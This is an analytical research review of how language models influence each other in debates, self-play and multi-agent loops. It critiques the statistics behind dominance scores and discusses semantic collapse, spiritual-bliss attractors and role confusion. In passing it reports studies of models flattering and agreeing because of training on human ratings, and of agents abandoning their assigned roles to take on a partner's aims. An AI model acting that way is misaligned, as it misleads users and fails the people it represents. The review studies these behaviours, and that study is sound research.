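A model wouldn't write the same last message if it debated the same topic with its own copy again. If the partner makes no difference, A's last message in a mixed debate is just another draw from the messages it writes in self-play. Alpha still doesn't average zero in that case, because A's self-play endpoint is both the starting point of its movement and one end of the line used to measure that movement.

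For example, suppose A ends at (0, 5) or (0, −5) with equal probability, and B always ends at (10, 0). Half the time, A ends in the same place in the mixed debate as in self-play, and its alpha is 0. The other half, it ends on the opposite side. The line from (0, 5) to B slopes downwards, so a jump down to (0, −5) counts as progress along it:

alpha_A = (0 × 10 + (−10) × (−5)) / (10² + 5²) = 50/125 = 0.4

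A jump in the other direction gives the same result, so A's average alpha is 0.2, although A is never any closer to B. B's alpha is always 0, so B appears to lead by 0.2.

In general, each endpoint is the model's average endpoint for the topic (a or b) plus a random deviation:

s_A = a + e

m_A = a + e′

s_B = b + f

The top of the fraction for alpha is then:

(e′ − e) · (b − a + f − e)

The deviations are independent and average zero. When the brackets are multiplied out, every term therefore averages zero except e · e, whose average is A's run-to-run variance, R_A. The bottom of the fraction is the squared distance between the two self-play endpoints, which averages D². With no influence, this gives:

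alpha_A ≈ R_A / D²

delta_A ≈ (R_B − R_A) / D²

The approximation works if the distance between the endpoints doesn't vary much from run to run. That assumption is reasonable with 384 coordinates but can fail badly with only one.

The model with more variable endpoints therefore looks easier to move. If two models have the same average endpoint and variance, D² is twice that variance, and both have an alpha of about 0.5 even if neither influences the other.

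Medical researchers know this problem well. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) describes trials in which blood-pressure drugs seemed to work best in the patients with the highest initial readings. The pattern disappeared under a more appropriate analysis. Some initial readings are high by chance, and those tend to be lower next time whatever the drug does. Similarly, a model's self-play endpoint can be unusual by chance, and its next conversation will then tend to end somewhere more typical even if its partner has no influence.

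### Which leads could be artefacts?

Ko and Geiping report how much each model's self-play endpoints vary across the 20 topics, but not across repeats of the same debate. Grok's variance across topics is 0.312, Gemini's is 0.072, and the mean squared distance between their endpoints is 0.484. If all of that variance were run-to-run noise, which is an extreme assumption, Gemini would appear to lead Grok by (0.312 − 0.072) / 0.484, or about 0.50, even with no influence.

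The table gives the same calculation for Gemini's other partners in the full set of pairings. Ko and Geiping do not report the values in the middle column, which are calculated from the published variances. A negative number means the partner leads.

| Partner | Gemini's lead with no influence | Gemini's reported lead |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 0.50 | 0.332 |
| Nemotron | 0.54 | 0.157 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.33 | −0.484 |
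| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | −0.245 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.20 | −0.396 |

Gemini has the least variable endings, so it would appear to lead every partner even without influencing them. Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Qwen lead it anyway, so this bias can't explain their leads. But Gemini's leads over Grok and Nemotron are smaller than the bias alone could produce, so they are not good evidence that Gemini draws either model towards itself. This may be why Gemini came behind both on some of Ko and Geiping's other measures of influence.

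For pairs without Gemini, the published distances give only an upper limit on the bias. Under the same assumption, the bias could account for at most 0.11 of Haiku's 0.538 lead over Nemotron and 0.02 of its 0.263 lead over Grok. The bias works against Haiku when it talks to GPT-4o mini or Qwen, so Haiku might have a real lead over Qwen despite their near-tie.

The leads of Qwen and GPT-4o mini over Grok and Nemotron are much less secure. They range from 0.08 to 0.28, and the limits on the bias range from 0.35 to 0.42, so the bias could account for all of these leads. GPT-4o mini's lead over GPT-4.1 nano, the main evidence that nano is malleable, is 0.364, and the bias could account for up to 0.35 of it.

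The bias also weakens the evidence from the ranking. The leads in the 15 pairings fit a single order, which would be unlikely if they were random. But the bias alone would always produce a single order too, from the least variable model to the most variable: Gemini, Qwen, GPT-4o mini, Haiku, Grok, Nemotron. This is the reported order with Haiku and Gemini swapped.

Adding more topics would narrow the interval around each dominance score, but the score would be just as biased. The intervals for each model's average alpha may also be too narrow, because Ko and Geiping resample endpoints as if they were separate observations, although all of a model's pairings share the same self-play endpoints. Zheng and colleagues warn about a similar problem with agents that have talked to each other. In their data, counting eight agents from one run as eight independent observations could overstate the effective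 sample size by a factor of up to 1.91.

### How much of the variation is noise?

The extreme assumption almost certainly exaggerates the bias. Debates about the death penalty and Pokémon GO probably end differently for reasons that would recur if the debates were repeated. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes this distinction for test scores, splitting their variance into two parts. Applied to endpoints, the split is:

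total variance = variance between topic averages + average run-to-run variance

Only the run-to-run part of the variance creates the bias. If that part is two-thirds of the variance for both Gemini and Grok, the bias is about 0.33, the same as Gemini's reported lead. If it is one-third, the bias is about 0.17, and half of the lead remains.

The share of noise could also differ between models. If Nemotron's variation were all noise and Haiku's were all reproducible, the bias could reach 0.54, enough to explain Haiku's largest lead. But three other leads are too large for the bias to explain, whatever share of each model's variation is noise. It could contribute only about 0.2 to Haiku's lead over GPT-4o mini (0.507), about 0.1 to Haiku's lead over Gemini (0.484), and about 0.2 to Qwen's lead over Gemini (0.396).

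A researcher could measure the bias directly by running self-play a second time on each topic and putting A's endpoint from that run into the formula for alpha in place of its mixed endpoint. The average result would be the null baseline. Ko and Geiping repeated some self-play debates with three random seeds, so they may already have the data to do this for a few models.

The second run could also remove the bias. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, deal with a related problem in neuroscience, where noise makes patterns of brain activity look further apart than they are. Their solution is to multiply differences from independent measurements, so that the same noise doesn't enter twice. If s′ is an endpoint from the second self-play run, the equivalent for alpha would be:

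corrected alpha_A = (m_A − s_A) · (s′_B − s′_A) / [(s_B − s_A) · (s′_B − s′_A)]

A's starting point and the line now come from different runs, so the numerator averages zero when there is no influence. The result would still be unstable for two models with similar average endpoints, because the denominator would be close to zero.

### Is off-axis drift more than ordinary variation?

Ko and Geiping constructed a null baseline for off-axis drift. They replaced model A's mixed endpoint with its self-play endpoint from a different topic, kept the line between the models the same, and recalculated the drift. The average was 0.752, compared with 0.817 in the real mixed debates. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005), but it is only 0.065.

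The difference varies a good deal by model:

| Model | Observed drift | Null baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 0.869 | 0.679 | 0.190 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.773 | 0.650 | 0.123 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.773 | 0.667 | 0.106 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.888 | 0.876 | 0.013 |
| Nemotron | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.005 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.734 | 0.748 | −0.014 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.788 | 0.950 | −0.162 |

This baseline is probably too high, because an endpoint from another topic also includes reproducible differences between topics. Consistent with this, Nano's mixed endpoints were closer to the line than its self-play endpoints from other topics, perhaps because the mixed endpoints came from a debate on the right topic. The true effect of changing the partner may therefore be larger than 0.065.

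Ko and Geiping don't report the same test for alpha. That test would probably give results close to those in the no-influence column for Gemini's pairings, because both treat all variation between topics as noise.

### Are the self-play regions really separate?

Ko and Geiping's separation score can't show whether there was any influence, since it is at least 1 for any set of endpoints. It also divides by the model's own variance, so a model can score highly just because its endpoints vary little. Gemini scores 4.08 and Haiku 2.31, although Haiku's centre is 0.57 from its neighbour's and Gemini's is only 0.28 from its neighbour's.

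A better test is whether the centres are further apart than expected by chance. If Grok and Gemini had the same true centre, random variation over 20 topics would typically separate their measured centres by about 0.14. They are 0.32 apart, so the difference looks real even though the regions overlap. Grouping endpoints by model gives a weak but positive silhouette score (0.066), which supports the same conclusion. Shuffled labels are an appropriate null baseline for that score.

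### Contraction and shared subject matter

Contraction avoids the bias in alpha. The two distances it compares each include one random deviation from each model, so without influence they would be about equal and contraction would be close to zero. The average contraction of 23.6% therefore can't come from the same bias.

The two mixed endpoints could still be more alike because they share a subject, since they come from the same debate and the two self-play endpoints come from separate ones. For example, in self-play on phones in schools, A's debate might end on emergency calls and B's on cheating, while in the mixed debate both models discuss emergency calls. Their last messages will then be more alike even if each model keeps its usual style. The models have influenced each other by answering each other, but neither has adopted the other's habits.

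A researcher can test this by taking A's last message from one debate with B and pairing it with B's last message from another debate between them on the same topic. Each model has still debated the other, but the two messages come from different conversations. If messages from the same debate are closer than the re-paired ones, something in that particular conversation brought them together. If both are equally close, and closer than in self-play, the models' general adaptation to each other is a better explanation. The test needs at least two mixed debates on each topic.

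Researchers have used similar tests on human conversations. *Analysing Cross-Speaker Convergence in Face-to-Face Dialogue* (2024) combined speech from people who had never talked to each other into 66 control dialogues. The speakers kept their original roles and were describing the same objects. The control dialogues showed how many expressions people would share just because they were talking about the same things.

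#### Re-pairing copies of GPT-5

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tried this on pairs of GPT-5 copies. The pairs played a game in which one player describes an abstract shape and the other has to pick it out from a board of 20 pieces. People who play this game together tend to develop short names for the shapes, such as "the batman". Wang and colleagues compared 45 GPT-5 pairs with 42 human pairs, then re-paired rounds from different games. The re-paired rounds always involved the same shape and came within two rounds of the same point in the game. The researchers also matched the number of turns and whether the guess was correct as closely as they could.

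For people, the odds that a turn contained an expression the pair shared were 6.85 times higher in real pairs than in re-paired ones, whose speakers had never talked to each other. For GPT-5, an average of 97.9% of turns contained a shared expression in real pairs and 98.2% in re-paired ones. Nearly all of the alignment in real GPT-5 pairs could therefore appear without the speakers influencing each other.

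The copies may still have influenced each other. GPT-5 wrote about 59 tokens per turn, compared with 7 for people, so almost any two of its descriptions would share an expression. Both figures are so close to 100% that this measure could easily miss a partner's influence. A measure of how much shared wording the pairs used over time did show a small gap between the real and re-paired GPT-5 games. Wang and colleagues call re-pairing a diagnostic check rather than a causal test, and the matching was imperfect. For example, the re-paired GPT-5 games had 14.7% fewer turns per round than the real ones.

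### What averaging changes

Contraction rose from 23.6% to 44.0% when Ko and Geiping averaged the endpoints over all topics before measuring it. They conclude that this averaging overstates how much the models converge.

The 44.0% is closer to a measure of how much the models' average habits converged, while the 23.6% measures how much closer two messages on the same topic became. Suppose two models' average endpoints are 6 units apart in self-play and 3 units apart in mixed debates, a contraction of 50%. If individual messages also vary, with a combined variance of 64, the typical distance between two messages falls only from √(36 + 64) = 10 to √(9 + 64) = 8.5, or by 15%.

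This matters most for models whose endings vary a lot. Even if Grok's and Gemini's average endpoints had merged completely, the typical distance between their messages would have fallen by only about 11%, assuming the rest of their variation stayed the same and remained unrelated. Grok's low contraction is therefore weak evidence that its partners had little influence on it.

For GPT-4o mini and Gemini, a complete merger would have reduced the distance by about 14%, but the reported reduction is 52.7%. Their messages must also have become more alike on particular topics or within particular conversations, as in the school uniform debate, where the two models repeated each other's compliments. Re-pairing would help show whether the similarity came from the topic or the conversation.

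Averaging the endpoints before calculating dominance changes which model leads in 7 of the 17 pairs. Some of these changes may be improvements, because averaging over 20 topics removes most of the random variation that biases alpha. Under the extreme assumption, the bias in Gemini's lead over Grok would fall from 0.50 to about 0.12. Calculating dominance topic by topic keeps real differences between topics from cancelling out, but it does not reduce the bias.

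Pooling conversations can also reveal a pattern that is hard to see in any one of them. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, gave two copies of a model opposing preferences and let them discuss a choice for ten rounds. They used the model's internal activity to score how far each copy agreed with the other. Within single conversations the score was erratic, changing direction on more than half of the turns. But when they pooled conversations about many different scenarios, the share of pairs that stated the same choice rose along a fairly simple curve:

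share in agreement after t turns = p × (1 − r^t)

Here p is the share of pairs that would eventually agree, and a lower r means that agreement approaches p faster. The curve's average error was about 7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a constant rate of agreement.

The same curve could appear without any influence. Suppose both copies naturally prefer option A, but one has instructions to prefer B. If that copy has a 10% chance of abandoning its instructions on each turn, whatever its partner writes, agreement will follow exactly the curve above with p = 1 and r = 0.9, reaching 65% of pairs after ten turns.

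## Do different models drift the same way whoever they talk to?

A model might become repetitive, friendly or spiritual in any long conversation, just as it might abandon its instructions at a steady rate whatever its partner writes. Self-play and mixed pairings both involve a partner, so the most direct test of such a common tendency is to run the model without one.

Whether different models drift the same way with every partner may depend on the kind of change. A conversation loses variety when it covers fewer subjects or repeats itself. It grows friendlier when the speakers agree with, praise or thank each other more. It can also settle on a specific theme, such as consciousness. The bliss conversations changed in all three ways, but each change can happen alone. For example, two models that repeat the same insult for 20 turns have lost variety without becoming friendlier.

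### A thousand rounds without a task

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) put three copies of the same model into a shared conversation with almost no instructions. The prompt told each copy that it existed in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and could act alone or with the others. The copies spoke in random order, and each saw the latest messages plus older ones that a search program retrieved from its memory. The main experiment ran five models three times each for 1,000 rounds: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Most of the other experiments used 200 rounds.

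By "semantic collapse", Kong and colleagues mean that a conversation explores new meanings less and less, and that separate conversations stay fairly close to each other. Their main measure is the distance from the start:

distance from start = 1 − cos(e_t, e_1)

Here e_t is the embedding of a block of ten rounds, and e_1 is that of the first block. The distance is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.192 over the last 500 rounds, with no clear trend. A second measure uses the same formula to compare blocks from the same point in separate runs.

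The models used new words throughout the conversation. In the last 200 rounds, about 0.7% of words had not appeared before, twice the rate that random draws from the same vocabulary would produce. A growing vocabulary is therefore poor evidence that models are still finding new things to discuss.

But neither distance directly measures whether a conversation has lost variety. A conversation about nothing but bread stays close to its start without having narrowed, while one that begins with ten subjects and ends by repeating a single chess opening may have moved a long way.

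Two other measures are better suited to this. The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different meanings in a sample. In samples of ten short fragments, it fell from about 7.2 in the first third of a conversation to 7.0 in the last third. The fall is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The other measure uses a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, and found that a block covered the equivalent of 2.4 topics in the first 100 rounds and 1.6 in the last 100.

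The conversations did narrow, but how much depends on the measure. The Vendi score barely moved, perhaps because its samples were made up of fragments only 16 tokens long, and even a conversation about one subject contains many different fragments of that length.

#### Do people narrow too?

Kong and colleagues also gave groups of three copies the opening questions of six discussions from Reddit's AskReddit forum. They compared the first 20,000 tokens of the models' answers with the first 20,000 of the human answers. In samples of 20 passages, people expressed about 11 effectively different meanings and the models about five.

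Little of this gap comes from drift, because the models were much less varied than people from the beginning. The models' variety fell slightly during the discussion while people's rose slightly, but the difference between these trends is only about an eighth of the gap.

The Reddit discussions also had far more than three contributors. Adjusting for this reduced the gap by about a quarter. Reddit users may answer the original question instead of the comment before theirs, which would keep their contributions varied.

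### What happens without a partner?

In another condition, Kong and colleagues ran a single copy for 200 rounds. They removed references to other speakers from its prompt but kept its memory, so it read only its own earlier output. The distance from the start again rose early and then levelled off.

The table compares the single copies with groups of three copies of the same model. Positive numbers mean the single copy moved further from its start.

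| Model | Difference in average distance from start |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.049 |
| GPT-4-mini | −0.004 |
| Phi-4 | −0.061 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.071 |

None of these differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the experiment had only three runs per model in each condition, so it could have missed a moderate effect of talking to others. A single copy also writes no replies, so its blocks probably contain less text, and this difference in length could affect the comparison.

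The result weakens accounts in which the partner causes the levelling-off. If levelling off required each speaker to exaggerate what the other just wrote, a model without a partner should keep exploring. The result is a better fit for Scott Alexander's image game, which has no second speaker. A partner could still make a conversation settle sooner, or for a different reason. Kong and colleagues report no Vendi score or topic count for single copies, so the evidence shows that a model without a partner stops moving away from its start, but not that it loses as much variety as models in conversation.

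Even if narrowing needs no partner, the partner may determine which subject the conversation narrows to. Suppose that every long conversation eventually sticks to one subject, and that Model A alone usually ends up on gardens and Model B on ships. This shared tendency doesn't tell us which subject they will settle on when A talks to B. If they nearly always end up on gardens, A has determined the subject, even though the conversation would have narrowed without A.

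### Do mixed groups keep more variety?

Kong and colleagues also tested mixed groups with one copy each of GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4. If conversations narrowed because identical models reinforce each other's habits, mixed groups should keep more variety. The table shows what they call late-stage diversity.

| Group | Late-stage diversity |
|---|---|
| Three copies of Phi-4 | 0.405 |
| Three copies of GPT-4-mini | 0.346 |
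| One of each model | 0.249 |
| Three copies of DeepSeek-V3 | 0.219 |

The mixed groups scored clearly lower than the Phi-4 and GPT-4-mini groups, and their small lead over the DeepSeek groups could be due to chance. They also scored below the three single-model groups' average of 0.323. In a separate analysis that Kong and colleagues treat as exploratory, mixed groups had about the same average distance from the start as single-model groups, and their separate runs were somewhat more alike (by 0.086, p = 0.028).

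These results don't support the idea that pairing different models keeps a conversation varied, a conclusion some readers drew from the compressed files of the February experiment. But they are weaker evidence about narrowing than they seem, because Kong and colleagues don't make clear whether late-stage diversity is the distance from the start or the distance between runs. Neither distance measures loss of variety directly, and the team reports the Vendi score and topic count only for groups of identical models.

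The scores also can't show which speaker influenced the others. Each block combines the text of all three speakers, so a score close to DeepSeek's could mean that the other two picked up DeepSeek's habits, or that all three changed in some other way.

### Two models in one loop

Better evidence that mixed pairs lose variety comes from an experiment with two older models. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, connected Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B with no prompt except an opening sentence from a novel, news story, scientific paper, Wikipedia article or list written by GPT-4o. The models then took turns adding up to 50 tokens to the text, each reading the other's output.

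Of 50 openings, 35 led to a repetitive loop within 25 turns, where a turn is one message from each model. The loops began at widely varying points. One conversation started with a sentence about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and then became a list that began "I like to go to the local grocery store" and continued with the pharmacy, the post office, the library and the bank. The other 15 conversations did not loop, but some jumped abruptly to computer code or numerical data.

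Each model's input was the other's text, so either could have ended a loop like this with a single 50-token reply that replaced the list with something else. Because the loops usually lasted until the end of the conversation, both models must have tended to continue repetitive text when they received it.

Both models tend to follow the text in front of them. Mistral continued the list because Llama had just written it, and Llama continued it because Mistral had. This is different from two models drifting the same way without influencing each other. Whichever model first writes something repetitive could therefore set the theme for both, and it could be a different model in the next conversation.

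Maiti and colleagues' experiment can't show whether one model usually started the loops. They ran only this pairing, so there is no self-play for comparison, and their count of 35 includes loops that either model may have started.

Ko and Geiping's debates involving Grok or Claude had little repetition, so loops don't always appear this quickly. Even if most models eventually lose variety, the choice of models affects how much they lose in 20 turns.

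### Does every model become friendlier?

Growing friendlier is common among models, but not as common as losing variety. Kong and colleagues measured changes in tone by comparing early and late embeddings with pairs of opposites such as "warm" and "cold". DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 became warmer over the conversation, while GPT-5.6 Luna became more detached. All four, however, moved from making statements towards asking questions.

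Debates show a similar split. Ko and Geiping scored agreement on a scale from −1 to 1. In self-play, Nemotron averaged 0.837 and Grok averaged 0.123. These averages cover whole debates, so they don't show how each model's agreement changed during a debate.

How much a model agrees depends considerably on its partner, even if most models have some general inclination to agree. Models agreed with Nemotron more than with their own copies, and with Grok less. The averages for Nemotron and Grok differ by about 0.45, which is large on a two-point scale, though they cover slightly different sets of partners.

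Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that something related to friendliness did rise across models. They gave six models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure beliefs about the world. On average, the models rated the world as better, safer, more interesting and more alive after self-play than without a conversation. Most of these scores rose even after conversations that never became spiritual.

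Part of the rise came from the prompt, which raised the scores somewhat even without a conversation. It offered the models "complete freedom" and included a request to engage authentically. The questionnaire also measures a model's outlook rather than how it treats its partner, so a model could describe the world as safe and still reject everything its partner writes.

### A theme that some models share

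In the same self-play conversations, some models other than Claude also reached spiritual bliss, but not every model did. Two copies of the same model received the open-ended prompt, and the first message was "Hello!". Four of the seven models reached the spiritual stages within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. The examples below come from late in individual conversations. Lopez-Sola and colleagues give no example for Claude Haiku 4.5.

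| Model | Reached the spiritual stages? | Late example |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | "In peaceful silence and deep recognition" |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | "[Presence.]", sent by both speakers |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Yes | "We met", followed by reflections on a completed circle |
| Qwen3 235B | Yes | "Forever in the quiet. Always. Yes." |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Mostly not | Instructions for turning a myth into a PDF |
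| Grok 4.3 | Mostly not | Appeals and hearings in an apparently fictional court case |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mostly not | None given |

Among the six models that answered the questionnaire, 21 of 30 conversations ended in the spiritual stages. The four models that usually reached those stages account for at most 20 of these conversations, so at least one conversation between copies of Grok or GPT-4.1 nano also ended there.

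Several models seem to share a tendency toward the spiritual state, which long open-ended dialogue reveals. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest instead that the state reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself and not the characteristics of a particular model. It does appear in models from four companies, but dialogue alone isn't enough, because Grok, nano and Haiku didn't reach it with the same prompt, opening and number of messages. From turn 20 onwards, the identity of the model accounts for 72% of the variation in the embedding dimension that best separates spiritual conversations from the rest.

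Grok's court case is a good example of a conversation that loses variety without becoming affectionate or spiritual. Message after message begins "Let's stay inside the flood docket and watch", followed by another hearing, order or appeal.

The scoring system hides this because its six phases follow the path of the original Claude conversations, with gratitude in phase 4 and the spiritual stages last. The Grok conversation reached none of these stages, so the judge model put it in phase 1, "initialization", as if it had hardly started.

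#### A different opening, a different theme

Even a model that regularly reaches the spiritual state doesn't do so from every opening. All five DeepSeek V4 Flash conversations that began with "Hello!" reached it. Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran three more with the same prompt but opened them with an arithmetic problem, and none of those reached it. Two other DeepSeek conversations, whose prompts cast the speakers as a tax accountant and as an accountant who helps clients evade taxes, did not reach it either.

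DeepSeek was talking to a copy of itself each time, so the theme can change without a change of partner. This matters for mixed pairings because the partner often writes the opening. If Grok opened with a legal question and DeepSeek never turned to spiritual themes, the question might be the reason, and a copy of DeepSeek might have had the same effect by asking it.

Very small differences may also be enough to change where a conversation ends up. Kong and colleagues ran some groups at a temperature of zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from word choice. Separate runs still ended up in different places, and for Phi-4 the average distance between them was 0.45. They attribute this to the speakers' names, which were assigned randomly in each run and which the models could use in conversation. The speaking order was also random, so names may not be the whole explanation.

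Outside text doesn't always have a lasting effect, however. Kong and colleagues added unrelated passages to the prompts of GPT-4-mini every 30 rounds, and the conversations changed direction only temporarily. The program didn't save these passages in the models' memory. A partner's messages do stay there, and the partner can return to the subject, so a persistent partner might have a more lasting effect.

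#### The models stay recognisable

If all models drifted to the same place, they should become harder to tell apart. Kong and colleagues tested this by training a program to recognise five models from 200-round conversations, then applying it to separate conversations of 1,000 rounds. The program identified the right model 93% of the time in the first 200 rounds and 99% in the last 200. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

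The models had therefore not become interchangeable, even though all their conversations had become less varied. Models can lose variety and still keep their own styles, and one model could draw another towards its style. But each conversation in this test was between copies of a single model, so the test doesn't show whether the models would remain as easy to recognise after talking to each other.

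### Where could a common tendency come from?

Models from different companies learn to predict the next token, mostly from similar collections of text, and then go through similar training as assistants. As Lopez-Sola and colleagues note, some models also learn from other models' output. These shared features may explain different parts of the drift.

#### Predicting the next token

Next-token prediction alone seems enough to cause a loss of variety. When Maiti and colleagues used base models, which have not been trained as assistants, most of the conversations still ended in loops. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that found a similar result without any conversation. Texts that were paraphrased repeatedly settled into a cycle between two versions. Wang and colleagues attributed the cycle to next-token prediction reinforcing itself, because a phrase already in the context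 is more likely to appear again and each repetition strengthens the pattern.

Kong and colleagues looked for this process inside a model. They ran the conversations through Llama 3 8B and examined its induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. In 759 cases where the current token had usually been followed by one particular token, that token was the model's top prediction 61% of the time. The heads' focus on such patterns also increased modestly as the conversations went on.

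This makes induction heads a plausible cause, but the analysis only shows that their activity accompanies repetition. Switching them off during a conversation would be a stronger test.

Kong and colleagues report another result that needs a null baseline. They divided words into common and rare ones based on the first 40 rounds, then checked how many were still in use at the end of 200 rounds. About 92% of the common words were, compared with only 17% of the rare ones, which they take as evidence that unlikely words gradually disappear. But a rare word is less likely than a common one to appear in any given later stretch of text, even if the vocabulary isn't narrowing, so any long conversation would show some gap. Running the same calculation on the Reddit discussions would show how much of the gap is specific to models.

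#### Training as an assistant

The models' similar training as assistants is a more likely explanation for their growing friendliness. Ko and Geiping note that researchers generally think models tend to agree with or flatter people because of training on human ratings. They also cite a study in which groups of model-based agents drifted towards the scientific consensus, apparently because of shared training data and this kind of training.

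The questionnaire about the world gives more direct evidence that such training makes models alike. Without a prompt or conversation, eight models rated the world less good, safe, interesting and alive than people did. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the same questions to two versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The version without assistant training answered within the human range on goodness, safety and aliveness, while the trained version scored lower on all three, close to the eight other models.

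Assistant training can thus move a model towards positions that other companies' models share. This evidence comes from only one pair of versions, though, and the questionnaire measures stated beliefs rather than behavior in conversation. Training also made Llama's view of the world bleaker, while long conversations made the models' views more positive, so the conversational drift isn't simply a continuation of the change from training.

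Kong and colleagues tried to reduce Llama 3 8B's tendency to agree by altering its internal activity. Its preference for answers that matched a person's stated views fell by 58%, but its conversations moved no further from their starting point than before. Conversations also levelled off as usual with two models whose makers had relaxed their safety restrictions.

These results count against flattery and safety training as the main causes of levelling off, but they don't rule out assistant training in general. The altered Llama sometimes became contrary instead of independent. When asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, it began its answer with "No", then called the equation a mathematical fact. The two less restricted models had still been trained for role-play and creative writing.

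Rewarding variety directly didn't work either. Kong and colleagues trained Qwen-7B to move away from its recent messages, its opening and the other speakers' messages, and it began to produce repetitive nonsense. In one run, much of this was variations on the words "next step" in English and Chinese, while the other two runs got stuck on different nonsense. Separate conversations were therefore further apart than before, although each had lost nearly all its variety.

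#### Why do only some models share a theme?

No single explanation fits the spiritual theme well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 come from the same company and the same generation, but only Sonnet regularly reaches the spiritual state. Models from three other companies reach it too, so one company's approach to training can't fully explain it.

The theme might come from human writing about machines, consciousness and enlightenment, and differences in assistant training might determine how easily each model reaches it. Similar assistant training at several companies might also have produced the theme independently, or some models might have picked it up from the output of others. Self-play results for the finished models fit all three explanations.

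Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest finding out when the bleaker view of the world appears by testing models whose developers publish a version after each stage of training. Self-play with the same versions could show when spiritual endings first appear and whether friendliness appears at the same stage.

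## Do roles, speaking order and chat format decide who follows?

A model may follow its partner because of its position in the conversation, such as speaking second, playing a customer instead of a salesman, or writing less. If a researcher gives model A the same position in every run, the effect of that position will look like a trait of A.

Both models normally read their partner's words under the user label, so the label doesn't favour either one by itself. But a model with a stronger habit of serving users might follow its partner more, and might stop doing so if the same words arrived under a different label.

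Models sometimes take the label on a message literally and assume a human sent it. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a game about sharing points, and a program sent each model the rules every round. In rare cases, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that "the human" had repeated the rules, although no human was taking part. In one game it counted up to the "SEVENTH reminder".

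### Customers who start selling

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of role confusion, *Echoing*. They use "echoing" to mean that an agent abandons its assigned role and takes on its partner's language, perspective or aims. They combined 22 customer agents with three seller agents into 66 pairings and ran over 2,500 conversations. Three of the four domains were commercial (hotel booking, car sales and supply-chain purchasing), and the fourth was a medical consultation.

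In one hotel-booking conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played the customer and OpenAI's GPT-5 played the hotel. The customer gave its name as John Smith, and the hotel confirmed the reservation. The customer then confirmed the same reservation to the hotel, addressed the hotel as Mr. Smith and added, "We look forward to welcoming you". In another conversation, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to buy battery cells. When the supplier couldn't find any in its catalogue, o3 offered to sell the supplier 100,000 cells for $320,000.

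Echoing rates depended heavily on the customer's model. Across the commercial domains, Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2 to 10%. GPT-4o ranged from 17% in supply-chain purchasing to 58% in car sales. Echoing was generally rarer in the medical consultations, but Llama 3.1 8B echoed in 30% of them, compared with 11.5% of conversations in the commercial domains.

The exact rates depend on which model judges the conversations. GPT-4o, which did the scoring, agreed with human reviewers on 91% of 150 conversations. But when four models judged another sample, the share they counted as echoing ranged from 28% for GPT-4o to 46% for GPT-4.1.

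#### Which role gives way?

Customers echoed more than sellers in all three commercial domains. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest this is because training prepares models to act as assistants, booking agents and salespeople, while humans play the customers. If so, playing the customer goes against what the model has learned to do.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the study tested 22 customers but only three sellers, and those sellers were chosen partly because they rarely echoed. Still, GPT-4o was one of the three, and it echoed in most car sales when it played the customer, which is hard to explain if echoing is a fixed trait of the model. The published rates are also averaged over the sellers, so they don't show whether customers echoed more with a seller model from another company.

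A model can copy its partner's voice without conceding to it. In one car sale, GPT-4o asked $35,500 for a Toyota and $500 more for a backup camera. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the customer, replied as if it were the salesman, saying it could "include the backup camera for you" and keep the total at $35,000. GPT-4o accepted. A measure of style would show Gemini following its partner, even though Gemini got the car and camera for $1,000 less than GPT-4o had asked.

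#### Longer conversations and stated roles

Echoing usually began late, at turn 7.6 on average, and became more likely as conversations went on. The original instructions may lose influence as the transcript grows. But most negotiations ended within ten turns, so turn seven or eight is also about when the seller confirms a deal and the customer has a confirmation to copy. To separate these explanations, a researcher could have the agents discuss something else for eight turns before they negotiate. If length is the cause, echoing should begin early in the negotiation.

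More explicit instructions didn't solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its high rate even when the prompt told it that it wasn't responsible for the hotel's business. Reasoning before each reply helped only a little (32.8%, compared with 37.7% without it). Some of the reasoning shows the confusion. In one case Gemini, playing the customer, wrote that "the user wants me to book a hotel room", although the text under the user label came from the hotel.

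A structured reply worked better, reducing echoing to 9%. Each agent had to fill in a field stating its role before writing its message, and the program passed only the message to the partner. The 9% can't be compared directly with the 70% because this test included only GPT and Claude Sonnet customers and left out the Gemini models, one of which had the highest rate. But if such a small change in format reduces following, some of a model's apparent willingness to yield must depend on the format.

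### Showing each agent its own side

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, changed the labels themselves. In their conversations, a "client" with an invented personality and a problem talks to a "responder". One client asked for help with financial planning, then in its next message asked the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Later it added, "I'm here for you."

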